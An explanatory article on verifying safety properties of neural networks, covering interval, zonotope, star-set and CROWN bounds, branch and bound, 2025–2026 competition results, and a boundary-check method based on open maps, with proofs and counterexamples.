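# Verifying safety properties of neural networks using topological methods

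## What has to be proved, and the topology it needs

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and returns another list of numbers. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that such a function gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. Topology is the study of the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as its boundary, the number of pieces it has, and its holes. In *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) presented their method as the first to use topological properties of networks for safety verification.

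### The verification problem

Write N for the network, a function from ℝᵐ (lists of m real numbers) to ℝⁿ. It works layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, most often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. A safety property needs two more ingredients, an input set X in ℝᵐ and a safe set S in ℝⁿ. It is the claim that

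N(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ X.

Liang and colleagues assume X is compact, which in ℝᵐ means it is bounded and contains its boundary. The reachable set N(X) consists of the outputs N(x) for all x in X, so the property holds exactly when N(X) lies inside S.

The most studied instance concerns image classifiers, and Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) define it in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. The network returns one score per label, and the highest score wins. Take an image x₀ with label k and a tolerance ε. Then X is the box of all images in which every pixel value is within ε of its value in x₀, and S is the set of score lists with yₖ > yⱼ for every other label j. The box is small but has many dimensions. For example, one benchmark in the field's annual competition uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so X has 3,072 dimensions, and sets ε to 1/255, one step of an 8-bit pixel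 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The other standard instance is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied a prototype made of 45 small networks. Each network reads five numbers: the distance to an intruding aircraft, the direction in which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and here the lowest score wins. Their property φ₃ covers a near head-on encounter:

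- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from that of the drone by at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly opposite);
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, the intruder at 960 or more.

These inequalities and the limits of the network's input range define X. The safe set S contains every list of scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. Katz and colleagues proved φ₃ for all 42 networks they checked it on.

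### Why testing does not settle it

According to Katz and colleagues, earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. A grid of 1.5 million single inputs over five dimensions would have about 17 values per dimension. Over a range of roughly 60,000 feet, 17 evenly spaced distances would be almost 3,800 feet apart. φ₃ concerns only a band 300 feet wide, so the grid could miss it altogether.

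A finer grid does not remove the difficulty. Consider the function

c · [max(0, x − a) − 2 max(0, x − a − w) + max(0, x − a − 2w)],

which a network can compute with three ReLUs. It is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2w, where it rises to a spike of height cw. Take any network that passes a finite list of tests, choose a and w so that the spike falls between the tested values of one input, and add the spike to the score of a wrong label. The new network agrees with the old one on every test and, if c is large enough, fails in between. Test results alone therefore cannot tell a safe network from an unsafe one. They could do so together with a bound on how fast the output changes between test points, but such a bound is itself a statement about infinitely many inputs and needs its own proof.

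### Proofs, estimates and counterexamples

A single counterexample, an input x* in X for which N(x*) lies outside S, refutes the property as stated, and anyone can check it by running the network once. It does not necessarily mean that the network is faulty. Another ACAS Xu property, φ₂, requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

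A verification method is sound if it never answers "safe" when the property is false. It is complete if it always settles the question, given enough time. A sound but incomplete method typically computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that is sure to contain the reachable set, and answers "unknown" if part of that set lies outside S. Complete methods go on to split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one again, which takes exponential time in the worst case, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance. Small networks are much easier in practice than the worst case suggests. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances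 within the limit of 116 seconds each, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 do not.

A proof is the answer "safe" from a sound method. An estimate is a conclusion from a sample of inputs. It may well be right, but it carries no guarantee for inputs outside the sample. SobolBox, one of the competition's entrants, samples the input set evenly, refines the extreme outputs it finds, and reports "holds" if nothing unsafe turns up. Kaulen and colleagues list this answer as "high-confidence but unsound". On 1,080 sentence-classification instances, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that 433 hold and found counterexamples to the other 647. SobolBox reported that 795 hold, so at least 362 of those answers must be wrong if the counterexamples stand. Over the whole regular track, SobolBox had the most incorrect results of any tool, 55 or 437 depending on whether the judges allowed for rounding error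 when they replayed a counterexample.

A sound algorithm does not guarantee a correct program, either. The same competition included SoundnessBench, a set of instances in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary search is unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. Two other verifiers, NeuralSAT and CORA, incorrectly answered "holds" on 12 and 18 of the instances, respectively. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a standard language for stating such properties, also points out that verifiers often treat a network as a function on the real numbers, although it runs in finite-precision arithmetic. A proof about the real-valued function is strong evidence about the network as it runs, but does not prove the property for it.

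### The topological vocabulary

A point of a set is an interior point if some small ball around it lies in the set. It is a boundary point if every ball around it also reaches outside the set. In an orange, the flesh is interior and the outer surface of the peel is the boundary. In the box around an image, the boundary consists of the images in which at least one pixel value has moved by the full ε. Both terms depend on the surrounding space. An infinitely thin sheet of paper has interior points as part of a plane, but none as part of three-dimensional space.

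A set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path inside it. (Strictly, this is path-connectedness, but the difference rarely matters for the sets in question.) It is simply connected if, in addition, every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. A rubber band lying on a table top can shrink this way, but not if it runs around a hole sawn through the table. A cavity is a different kind of hole, a hollow enclosed on all sides like the space inside a tennis ball. The ball's rubber shell has a cavity but is still simply connected, because a band stretched around it can shrink to a point while staying on the surface.

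Liang and colleagues require the safe set S to be simply connected, and they note that boxes, ellipsoids and convex polyhedra all are. The safe set of φ₃ is too, though this is less obvious because it is not convex. Let p be the list in which "clear of conflict" scores 1 and every other advisory scores 0. If some advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict" in a list y, it also does so everywhere on the straight line from y to p. The set can therefore shrink to p along straight lines, so it is simply connected and has no cavity. In three or more dimensions, a simply connected set can still have a cavity. For example, a safe set shaped like the tennis ball would meet the requirement but have an unsafe pocket in the middle.

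Two kinds of map matter for verification. A homeomorphism is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous, like reshaping a lump of clay without tearing it or pressing separate parts together. Between compact sets in a space of the same dimension, it maps boundary onto boundary and interior onto interior. An open map satisfies a weaker condition, which is that it sends every open set (a set all of whose points are interior) to an open set. The boundary of the output then always comes from the boundary of the input, but some of the input's boundary may end up inside the output. For example, when a light directly above a solid ball casts its shadow on a flat floor, the rim of the shadow comes from the ball's equator, but the north pole, which is also on the surface, lands in the middle of the shadow. ReLU is not an open map. It sends the interval from −1 to 1 onto the interval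 from 0 to 1, and the end point 0 comes from interior points such as −0.5.

A classifier's decision region for a label is the set of inputs that receive that label. The decision boundary is where two labels tie for the best score. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) shows a three-label example in which one region has two separate pieces and a hole, while the other two have odd bulges caused by outliers in the training data. The extra piece and the hole are topological features, but the bulges are not, because stretching can smooth them away.

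Betti numbers turn such descriptions into counts. β₀ is the number of connected pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops around holes, β₂ the number of cavities, and so on in higher dimensions.

| Shape | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hollow ball | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The calculation is linear algebra. Build the shape from points, edges, triangles and tetrahedra, and let ∂ₖ be the matrix that sends each k-dimensional building block to its edge: an edge to its two end points, a triangle to its three sides. Combinations of blocks that ∂ₖ sends to zero are closed, like a loop. Some closed combinations are merely the edge of something one dimension up, and these do not surround a hole. Hence

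βₖ = (number of k-blocks − rank of ∂ₖ) − rank of ∂ₖ₊₁.

Three points and the three edges between them form a ring. ∂₁ has rank 2, so β₀ = 3 − 2 = 1 and β₁ = (3 − 2) − 0 = 1. Adding the triangle fills in the ring to make a disc, so ∂₂ has rank 1 and β₁ drops to 0. Similarly, the four faces of a tetrahedron form a hollow ball, where ∂₂ has rank 3 and β₂ = 4 − 3 = 1. Filling in the tetrahedron lowers β₂ to 0. These calculations require the shape to be known. When only sample points are available, researchers use persistent homology, which records the range of scales over which each piece or hole exists.

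### Two different questions

Verification uses topology in two ways. The first is to help determine whether the safety property holds, that is, whether N(X) lies in S, by using facts about boundaries and maps to reduce the part of X that has to be checked. The second is to describe the shape of the set of all safe inputs, or of a decision region, including how many pieces it has and whether it has holes. Knowing these features does not establish that N(X) lies in S.

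Suppose a classifier with two inputs outputs "cat" when the first input is positive and "dog" otherwise. The cat region is a half-plane, which is a single piece without holes. Let ε be 0.1. The box around (3, 0) lies well inside the region, so the property holds there. It fails for the box around (0.05, 0), because that box contains (−0.05, 0), which the classifier labels "dog". The region and its Betti numbers are the same in both cases, but the distance to the decision boundary differs, and topology does not measure distance. The property can also hold when the region has a hundred pieces, as it does for a box deep inside one of them. An exact map of the region would be enough to decide whether the property holds, but a count of its pieces and holes is not.

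Real image classifiers behave much like the half-plane. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took 1,000 pairs of images to which a network called CaffeNet gave the same label, and searched for a path between each pair that stayed inside the decision region. They always found one. They also always found one when CaffeNet had originally put the second image in another class and an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to alter the label, had moved it into the region. These results are estimates, because the researchers checked each path only at sampled points. The region appears to be in one piece, yet every perturbed image in the second experiment is a counterexample to the claim that its original keeps its label under changes of that size. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision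 Regions in Image Classifiers*, make the same distinction between the topology of a region, which is global, and the distance from a given image to the nearest input with another label, which is local.

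## The standard check: propagating the whole input set

Most verification tools use reachability analysis rather than topology. They compute a set that contains every output of the first layer, pass that set through the second layer, and continue to the end of the network. The final set over-approximates N(X), so if it lies inside the safe set S, the property holds. Topological methods have to do better than this whole-set check, but several of them also use it as a component. The boundary check, for example, runs the same computation on pieces of the boundary of X.

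### Intervals

The simplest sets to propagate are boxes. Suppose every entry of x lies between the matching entries of a lower bound l and an upper bound u. An output of the affine layer y = Wx + b is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and each input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries replaced by zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries replaced by zero. Then

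W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ y ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

ReLU never decreases, so it sends the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

These bounds are exact for each number taken alone, but they lose track of how the numbers depend on each other. Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs,

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½), for x between −1 and 1.

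For inputs up to x = 1, the function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) is 0 until x = 0, rises to ½ at x = ½, and stays there. Interval propagation bounds the first ReLU by [0, 1] and the second by [0, ½], so it bounds g by [−½, 1]. No input reaches the upper bound of 1, because the first ReLU would need x = 1 and the second would need x ≤ ½. If the safe set is "at most 0.6", the property holds, but interval propagation returns "unknown" because its upper bound is above 0.6.

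### The wrapping effect

In a deep network this loss compounds. For example, if the input set is the square [−1, 1]² and each affine layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, the true set after one layer is a diamond with corners on the axes at distance √2 from the centre. The smallest axis-parallel box around it has side 2√2 and area 8. The analysis then applies the second rotation to this box instead of the diamond. The corners of the box land on the axes at distance 2, so the next box has side 4 and area 16, while the true set is the original square again, with area 4. Every further rotation doubles the area of the box, so after ten rotations it is 4,096, while the true area is still 4.

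This growth in error from enclosing the set again at each layer is called the wrapping effect. For k layers with the same weight matrix, the widths grow roughly like ρᵏ, where ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the matrix of absolute weights. For the rotation, ρ is √2. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect in classifiers of handwritten digits, using intervals instead of tighter bounds in parts of the network to save memory. This changed the final bounds by less than 0.0000001 in the shallowest network, by up to 5.6 in one twice as deep, and by up to 792 in one three times as deep.

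### Zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

A zonotope avoids the problem in affine layers by keeping a record of where each part of the set came from. It consists of all points

c + t₁g₁ + … + tₘgₘ, with every tᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors gᵢ are the generators. The square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). An affine layer applies W to the centre and to each generator and adds b to the centre, which is exact. After two rotations the generators are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which give back the original square.

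The error now comes only from ReLUs, and only from unstable ones, those whose input can be either positive or negative. If the input lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, a common choice is to enclose the graph of ReLU in a slanted strip,

ReLU(x) = λx + μ + μt, with λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and some t between −1 and 1.

The new variable t adds a generator. For g, the zonotope gives [−½, ⅞], only slightly better than intervals. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) points out that in a large network the number of generators can approach the number of neurons, and that the running time grows in proportion to the number of generators. It also notes that the error of all such methods accumulates with network depth and the size of the input set.

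A star set has the same form, but the coefficients may satisfy any system of linear inequalities, Pt ≤ q, instead of just lying between −1 and 1. It is the basic representation in NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University whose third version Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, presented in September 2026. There are two ways to pass a star set through an unstable ReLU. The exact way cuts the set in two, one part where the input is positive and one where it is negative, so the number of sets can double at each unstable neuron. The approximate way keeps a single set and describes the ReLU's output y by three inequalities,

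y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

which form a triangle around the graph. Computing bounds then means solving linear programs. For g, the approximate way gives [−¼, ¾].

Tumlin and colleagues ran both analyses on 20 instances of φ₃, the head-on property of ACAS Xu. The exact analysis proved 8, found 3 violations and hit the 900-second limit on the other 9. The approximate analysis proved 10, also found 3 violations and left 7 unknown, taking 0.7 seconds on average. The violations presumably come from the three networks on which Katz and colleagues did not check φ₃. A commercial library that could only use interval bounds for this kind of property proved none. Star sets work less well on larger networks. On 30 instances from a benchmark of convolutional networks, the approximate analysis proved none, found 10 violations and left 20 unresolved.

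Zonotopes and star sets have flat faces, so they fit curved sets badly. A Taylor model can represent curvature because it consists of a polynomial in the inputs and an interval that contains the remaining error. For example, the activation function tanh(x) equals x − x³/3 to within 0.004 for all x between −0.5 and 0.5. Passing the polynomial through the next layer preserves both the curvature and the dependence on the inputs. But the number of terms grows quickly with the number of inputs and the degree, so tools have to move high-order terms into the interval. ReLU has a kink at zero, where no Taylor expansion exists. Taylor models are therefore most useful for small networks with smooth activations, especially controllers.

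### Linear bounds and the CROWN family

CROWN, the method behind the strongest current tools, works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU in that layer with a linear bound in terms of its input, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The upper bound on an unstable ReLU is the top side of the triangle, u(x − l)/(u − l). The lower bound is any line αx with α between 0 and 1.

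In g, the first ReLU has a plus sign, so an upper bound on g needs an upper bound on that ReLU, namely (x + 1)/2. The second has a minus sign and needs a lower bound, α(x − ½). This gives

g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − ½).

With α = 0 the right-hand side can be as large as 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = ½ the terms in x cancel and the bound is ¾. α-CROWN chooses these slopes by gradient ascent, which makes a large difference in deep networks with thousands of slopes to choose.

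Because each ReLU is relaxed separately, no slope brings the bound on g below ¾, although the true maximum is ½. Verification researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. One inequality on both neurons together, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) ≤ ½, would remove the gap in the example, but finding good joint inequalities for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) discusses this barrier and computes joint inequalities only for a few neurons that seem to cause the most error. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries on digit classifiers.

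### Splitting the input set

Smaller sets produce smaller errors, so a verifier can cut X into cells and check each one. On a cell of width w to the right of x = ½, interval bounds place g within [½ − w, ½ + w]. Twenty cells of width 0.1 are enough to prove that g ≤ 0.6, even with plain intervals.

The amount of computation grows with the number of cells, and cutting each of d inputs into k parts produces kᵈ cells. With k = 20, that is 3.2 million for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, just halving the range of every input gives 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. Practical tools split only the cells that fail. In the example, six cells would be enough, one from −1 to ½ and five of width 0.1 above ½. Splitting selectively works well when a network has few inputs, but it does not change the worst case.

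### Branch and bound over ReLUs

Alternatively, we can split on the sign of a ReLU's input, here the first ReLU of g. If x is negative, both ReLUs output 0, so g = 0. If x is 0 or more, the first ReLU outputs x, and the lower bound with α = 1 on the second gives g ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½. In both cases g is below 0.6, so a single split proves the property.

| Method | Range computed for g |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1 |
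| Zonotope | −0.5 to 0.875 |
| Approximate star set, or linear bounds with the best slopes | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| Linear bounds after one ReLU split | 0 to 0.5 |
| True range | 0 to 0.5 |

Branch and bound does this systematically. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe it as a queue of subproblems, each of which fixes the signs of some ReLUs:

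1. Take a subproblem from the queue and compute a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds.
2. If the bound is positive, the subproblem is finished.
3. If it is negative, pick another ReLU and add two subproblems to the queue, one for each sign.
4. If the queue is empty, the property holds.

A negative bound may be a false alarm, so the verifier also runs the network on the input that looks worst. If the output is unsafe, the search can stop. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The original problem has a bound of −2.1, which is a false alarm, and both halves also give false alarms. Of the four quarters, two have a bound of 0.4 and are finished, one has a bound of −0.3 and is a false alarm, and one has a bound of −1.4 and contains a real counterexample. Checking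 the half with the lower bound first would have avoided two of these steps. On image classifiers, this reordering made verification up to 80 times faster.

Once the signs of all ReLUs are fixed, the network is a single affine function on the remaining inputs, and a linear program can solve that case exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks. With K unstable ReLUs there can be up to 2ᴷ cases, which is consistent with the problem's hardness, but good bounds usually end the search well before it reaches that many. Ren and colleagues report tree sizes between 163 and 2,535 for α,β-CROWN on five image classifiers.

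α,β-CROWN combines all of this. The β stands for extra variables, one for each fixed sign, that build the sign constraints into the linear bounds. They make it unnecessary to solve a linear program for every subproblem, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

### Results in 2026

The field's annual competition gives the best picture of what these methods achieve. Its 2025 edition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and no incorrect results. NNV settled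 1,991 (59%).

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, shows how much branching contributes. It looks for counterexamples and then tries α-CROWN without branching. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, whereas α,β-CROWN, which does branch, proved all of them.

The share of settled instances varies a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by NNV |
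|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 95.2% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 52.5% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 45.0% |
| VGG16 classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 0% |

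These percentages do not reliably rank the benchmarks by difficulty. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the designers removed instances that plain CROWN could already prove. The VGG16 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all of them. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT's proofs need independent confirmation because it had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, since the designers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples.

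Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result, which was on the benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 incorrect results.

### What remains out of reach

As of late 2026, whole-set verification settles almost every instance for small networks with few inputs, and most instances for image classifiers with a few million parameters and very small perturbations. The limit depends on more than parameter count. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and tools handle nearly all of them. Transformers become difficult to verify even before they reach 100,000 parameters, because their attention layers multiply uncertain quantities and are much harder to bound than ReLUs. NNV3 does not support attention layers. Large language models are far beyond this range.

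Image classifiers also become harder to verify as they become more accurate. One of the new benchmarks in 2026 uses networks trained specifically to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues report that the most accurate of them labels 85.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the label is correct and stays the same under changes of 2/255 for only 60.3% of images, and it ran out of time on another 14.3%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With changes of 8/255, the proven share falls to about 35%, and the networks trained for that tolerance label only about 57% of ordinary images correctly.

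Memory is another constraint. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the computation between two GPUs. For a network with about a billion weights but only one hidden layer, this cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, the same scheme relies on the interval bounds that caused the errors of up to 792. Another scheme, which divides only the weights, leaves the bounds unchanged. It saved 34 to 39% of memory on wide networks but nothing in branch and bound, where a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1.5 gigabytes because every subproblem in a batch has its own slopes α. More GPUs will not help much until tools can divide those slopes too.

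For larger networks, some tools switch from proofs to estimates. NNV3 has a mode that samples inputs, fits a simpler model to the network's outputs, and uses another 9,230 samples to decide how much to enlarge the resulting set. With 99.9% confidence, the output for a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% probability of lying in the enlarged set. This took about two minutes for each of three properties of an object detector. However, the set can miss the outputs of rare inputs, which may include counterexamples.

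*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this approach to models as large as GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It uses zonotope-like bounds, widened by a safety factor, to check whether the predicted next word stays the same under small changes to the model's input. A factor of 1.5 produced some false certificates. A factor of 2 produced none in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but reduced the share of certified GPT-2 cases from 54% to 40% at one perturbation size. Since only tests support the choice of factor, these certificates are estimates as well.

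## When checking the boundary of the input set is enough

A whole-set check has to account for every input in X. For some networks, checking only the boundary of X is enough, because if every input there gives a safe output, so does every input in the interior. The argument requires that the network be an open map and that the safe set not enclose a pocket of unsafe outputs. The papers that brought the method to neural networks state the condition on the safe set too weakly.

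### Origin in differential equations

Bai Xue and three colleagues first developed the method for systems that follow differential equations, in *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis* (2016). Xue later co-authored both neural-network papers on the method. The 2016 paper aims to show that a system reaches its target and avoids dangerous states from every starting state in a compact set. Its method computes where the boundary of the starting set can go over time, whereas the conventional approach computes this for the whole set.

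A drop of dye carried by a smooth flow shows why this works. If each starting point has a unique path, two particles can never be in the same place at the same time, and running the flow backwards recovers where each one started. The map from starting positions to later positions is therefore a homeomorphism, so particles on the drop's surface stay on its surface.

*Safe Over- and Under-Approximation of Reachable Sets for Delay Differential Equations* (Xue, Mosaad and colleagues) extended the method to systems that react with a delay. Two such systems can be in the same state now and still move apart, because their histories differ. Their paths can therefore cross, and the map may stop being a homeomorphism. The paper gives a limit on the delay below which the map remains a homeomorphism. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reach Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (Xue, Wang and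 colleagues, 2018) derived a higher limit, which in one example allows delays of up to 2.50, compared with 0.66 under the earlier limit.

A neural ordinary differential equation is a network whose output is the solution of a learned differential equation after a fixed time. Such a network is invertible, so the method applies to it directly. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) applied the method to these and other invertible networks in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*. They suggested exploring open maps as a weaker condition, and added that case in their 2023 paper.

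### The theorem and its proof

In this section, ∂X is the boundary of X, and the unsafe set is the complement of S. A piece of the unsafe set is one of its connected components.

**Theorem.** Let X be compact, let N be continuous and open, and suppose the unsafe set has no bounded connected component. If N(x) ∈ S for every x in ∂X, then N(x) ∈ S for every x in X.

The first step is to show that the boundary of N(X) lies in N(∂X). Since X is compact and N is continuous, N(X) is compact and contains its own boundary. Any boundary point y of N(X) is therefore the output of some x in X. If x were an interior point of X, some open ball B around x would lie in X. N(B) would then be an open set that contains y and lies in N(X), so y would be an interior point of N(X). But y is a boundary point, so x must be in ∂X.

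Now suppose that all boundary inputs are safe, but some input in X gives an unsafe output y. Let U be the piece of the unsafe set that contains y. U is unbounded and N(X) is bounded, so U also contains a point z outside N(X). Walk from y to z without leaving U. The walk starts in N(X) and ends outside it, so somewhere it meets the boundary of N(X). By the first step, that meeting point is the output of a boundary input and is therefore safe. This is a contradiction, because the whole walk is in the unsafe set. (Some odd sets are connected but have no path between certain points. The argument still works for them, since any connected set with points inside and outside N(X) contains a boundary point of N(X).)

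Liang and colleagues state the first step as a proposition about open maps. They cite a lemma in *Reach-Avoid Verification for Nonlinear Systems Based on Boundary Analysis* for the conclusion that the outputs are safe.

The input set X has to be bounded. Suppose X is the half-line x ≥ 0, the network N is the identity, and the safe outputs are those that are at most 1. Then N maps the only boundary input, 0, to a safe output, but maps the input 2 to an unsafe one.

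When S is defined by linear inequalities, the result has a more direct proof. Each inequality has the form c · y ≤ b, where c is not zero. If N is open, c · N(x) cannot have a maximum at an interior input, because nearby inputs produce every value in a small interval around it, including larger ones. The maximum over X must therefore be on ∂X, so an inequality that holds on ∂X holds on all of X.

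### The algorithm and its two answers

The published algorithm has three steps:

1. Divide ∂X into parts. A box with m inputs has 2m faces, and on each face one input is fixed at its lower or upper limit.
2. Compute an over-approximation of the outputs of each part, using any sound whole-set method, such as intervals, zonotopes or star sets.
3. If all the over-approximations lie in S, answer "Safe". Otherwise answer "Unknown".

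A "safe" result is a proof, provided that the conditions of the theorem hold. The over-approximations contain the real outputs of the boundary inputs and lie inside S, so those outputs are in S. By the theorem, the outputs of the interior inputs are then in S too.

The answer can be "Unknown" even when the network is safe, because an over-approximation usually contains points that the network never outputs. Both papers by Liang and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs, five hidden tanh neurons and two outputs. The input set is the unit square, and the safe set requires the first output to be between −3.85 and −1.85 and the second between −0.9 and 1.7. With interval bounds on the four undivided edges of the square, the answer is "Unknown" because the bounds are too loose. Cutting the edges into 400 parts tightens the bounds, and the answer becomes "Safe".

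A verifier can look for a real counterexample by running the network on individual boundary inputs. These belong to X, so a single unsafe output refutes the property. Under the conditions of the theorem, searching the boundary is enough, because if any input in X is unsafe, some boundary input is too. If S is closed and the verifier alternates between splitting the boundary more finely and testing more points on it, it will eventually settle every case except those in which the property holds but some boundary output lies exactly on the edge of S.

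### Why the network need not be one-to-one

Nothing in the proof requires different inputs to give different outputs. Consider the map

N(x, y) = (x² − y², 2xy)

on the ring of points whose distance from the origin is between ½ and 1. It squares this distance and doubles the angle, so (x, y) and (−x, −y) have the same output. The determinant of its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is 4(x² + y²), which is never zero on the ring. By the inverse function theorem, N is then invertible in a small neighbourhood of every point, and this makes it open. The two boundary circles of the ring map to circles of radius ¼ and 1, each covered twice, and these two circles form the boundary of N(X). The boundary check is valid here even though every output comes from two inputs.

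To identify suitable networks, Liang and colleagues take a non-zero Jacobian determinant throughout X as proof that a network is one-to-one on X. This does not follow from the inverse function theorem, which guarantees invertibility only near each point. The inference fails even when X is a box, as their input sets are. The map (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has a non-zero determinant everywhere, but it gives the same output for y and y + 2π, so it is not one-to-one on a box that spans more than 2π in y. The mistake does not affect their "Safe" answers, because the theorem that justifies checking only the boundary needs just openness, which follows from invertibility near each point.

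Dropping the one-to-one requirement allows more networks to be verified this way. A homeomorphism between full-dimensional sets needs as many outputs as inputs. As Liang and colleagues point out, a typical classifier of handwritten digits has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so it cannot be a homeomorphism. It can still be an open map if its layers meet certain conditions on their widths, weights and activation functions. Some boundary inputs may then map to the interior of N(X), just as the top of a ball projects to the interior of its shadow. Checking these inputs adds no new safety requirement, because they belong to X and their outputs must be safe anyway.

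In their work on disturbances, Xue and colleagues had already moved beyond one-to-one maps. They consider all the states that a system with an unknown disturbance can reach under at least one possible disturbance. Different starting states can lead to the same final state, so no single homeomorphism produces this reachable set. Still, only states on the boundary of the starting set can lead to the boundary of the reachable set. Under any fixed disturbance, an interior starting state leads to a final state in the interior of the set reachable under that disturbance. The full reachable set contains that set, so the final state is in the interior of the full set too.

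Being one-to-one is not sufficient either if the network has more outputs than inputs. The map x ↦ (x, x²) on the interval from −1 to 1 is one-to-one and has a continuous inverse on its image. If an output is safe when its second coordinate is at least ½, both end points pass, with outputs (−1, 1) and (1, 1), but the input 0 fails, with output (0, 0). The map is not open because its image is a curve, which has no interior in the plane. This failure cannot happen when the network has equal numbers of inputs and outputs, because a continuous one-to-one map between spaces of the same dimension is open, by Brouwer's theorem on invariance of domain.

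### How the check fails without openness

Let X be the square [−1, 1]², let

N(x, y) = (1 − x² − y², y),

and let the safe set be "first output at most 0.5". This safe set is a half-plane, so it meets every condition in this section. On the boundary of the square, x or y is 1 or −1, so x² + y² is at least 1 and the first output is at most 0. Every boundary input is safe, with room to spare. But the centre of the square maps to (1, 0), which is unsafe. In fact all inputs within about 0.71 of the centre are unsafe, and they make up 39% of the square. A verifier that applied the boundary check anyway would answer "Safe".

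N folds the square along the line x = 0, because (x, y) and (−x, y) have the same output. Points on the fold are in the interior of the square, but their outputs form the curved right-hand edge of N(X). The boundary of N(X) therefore does not come only from ∂X, so the first step of the proof fails.

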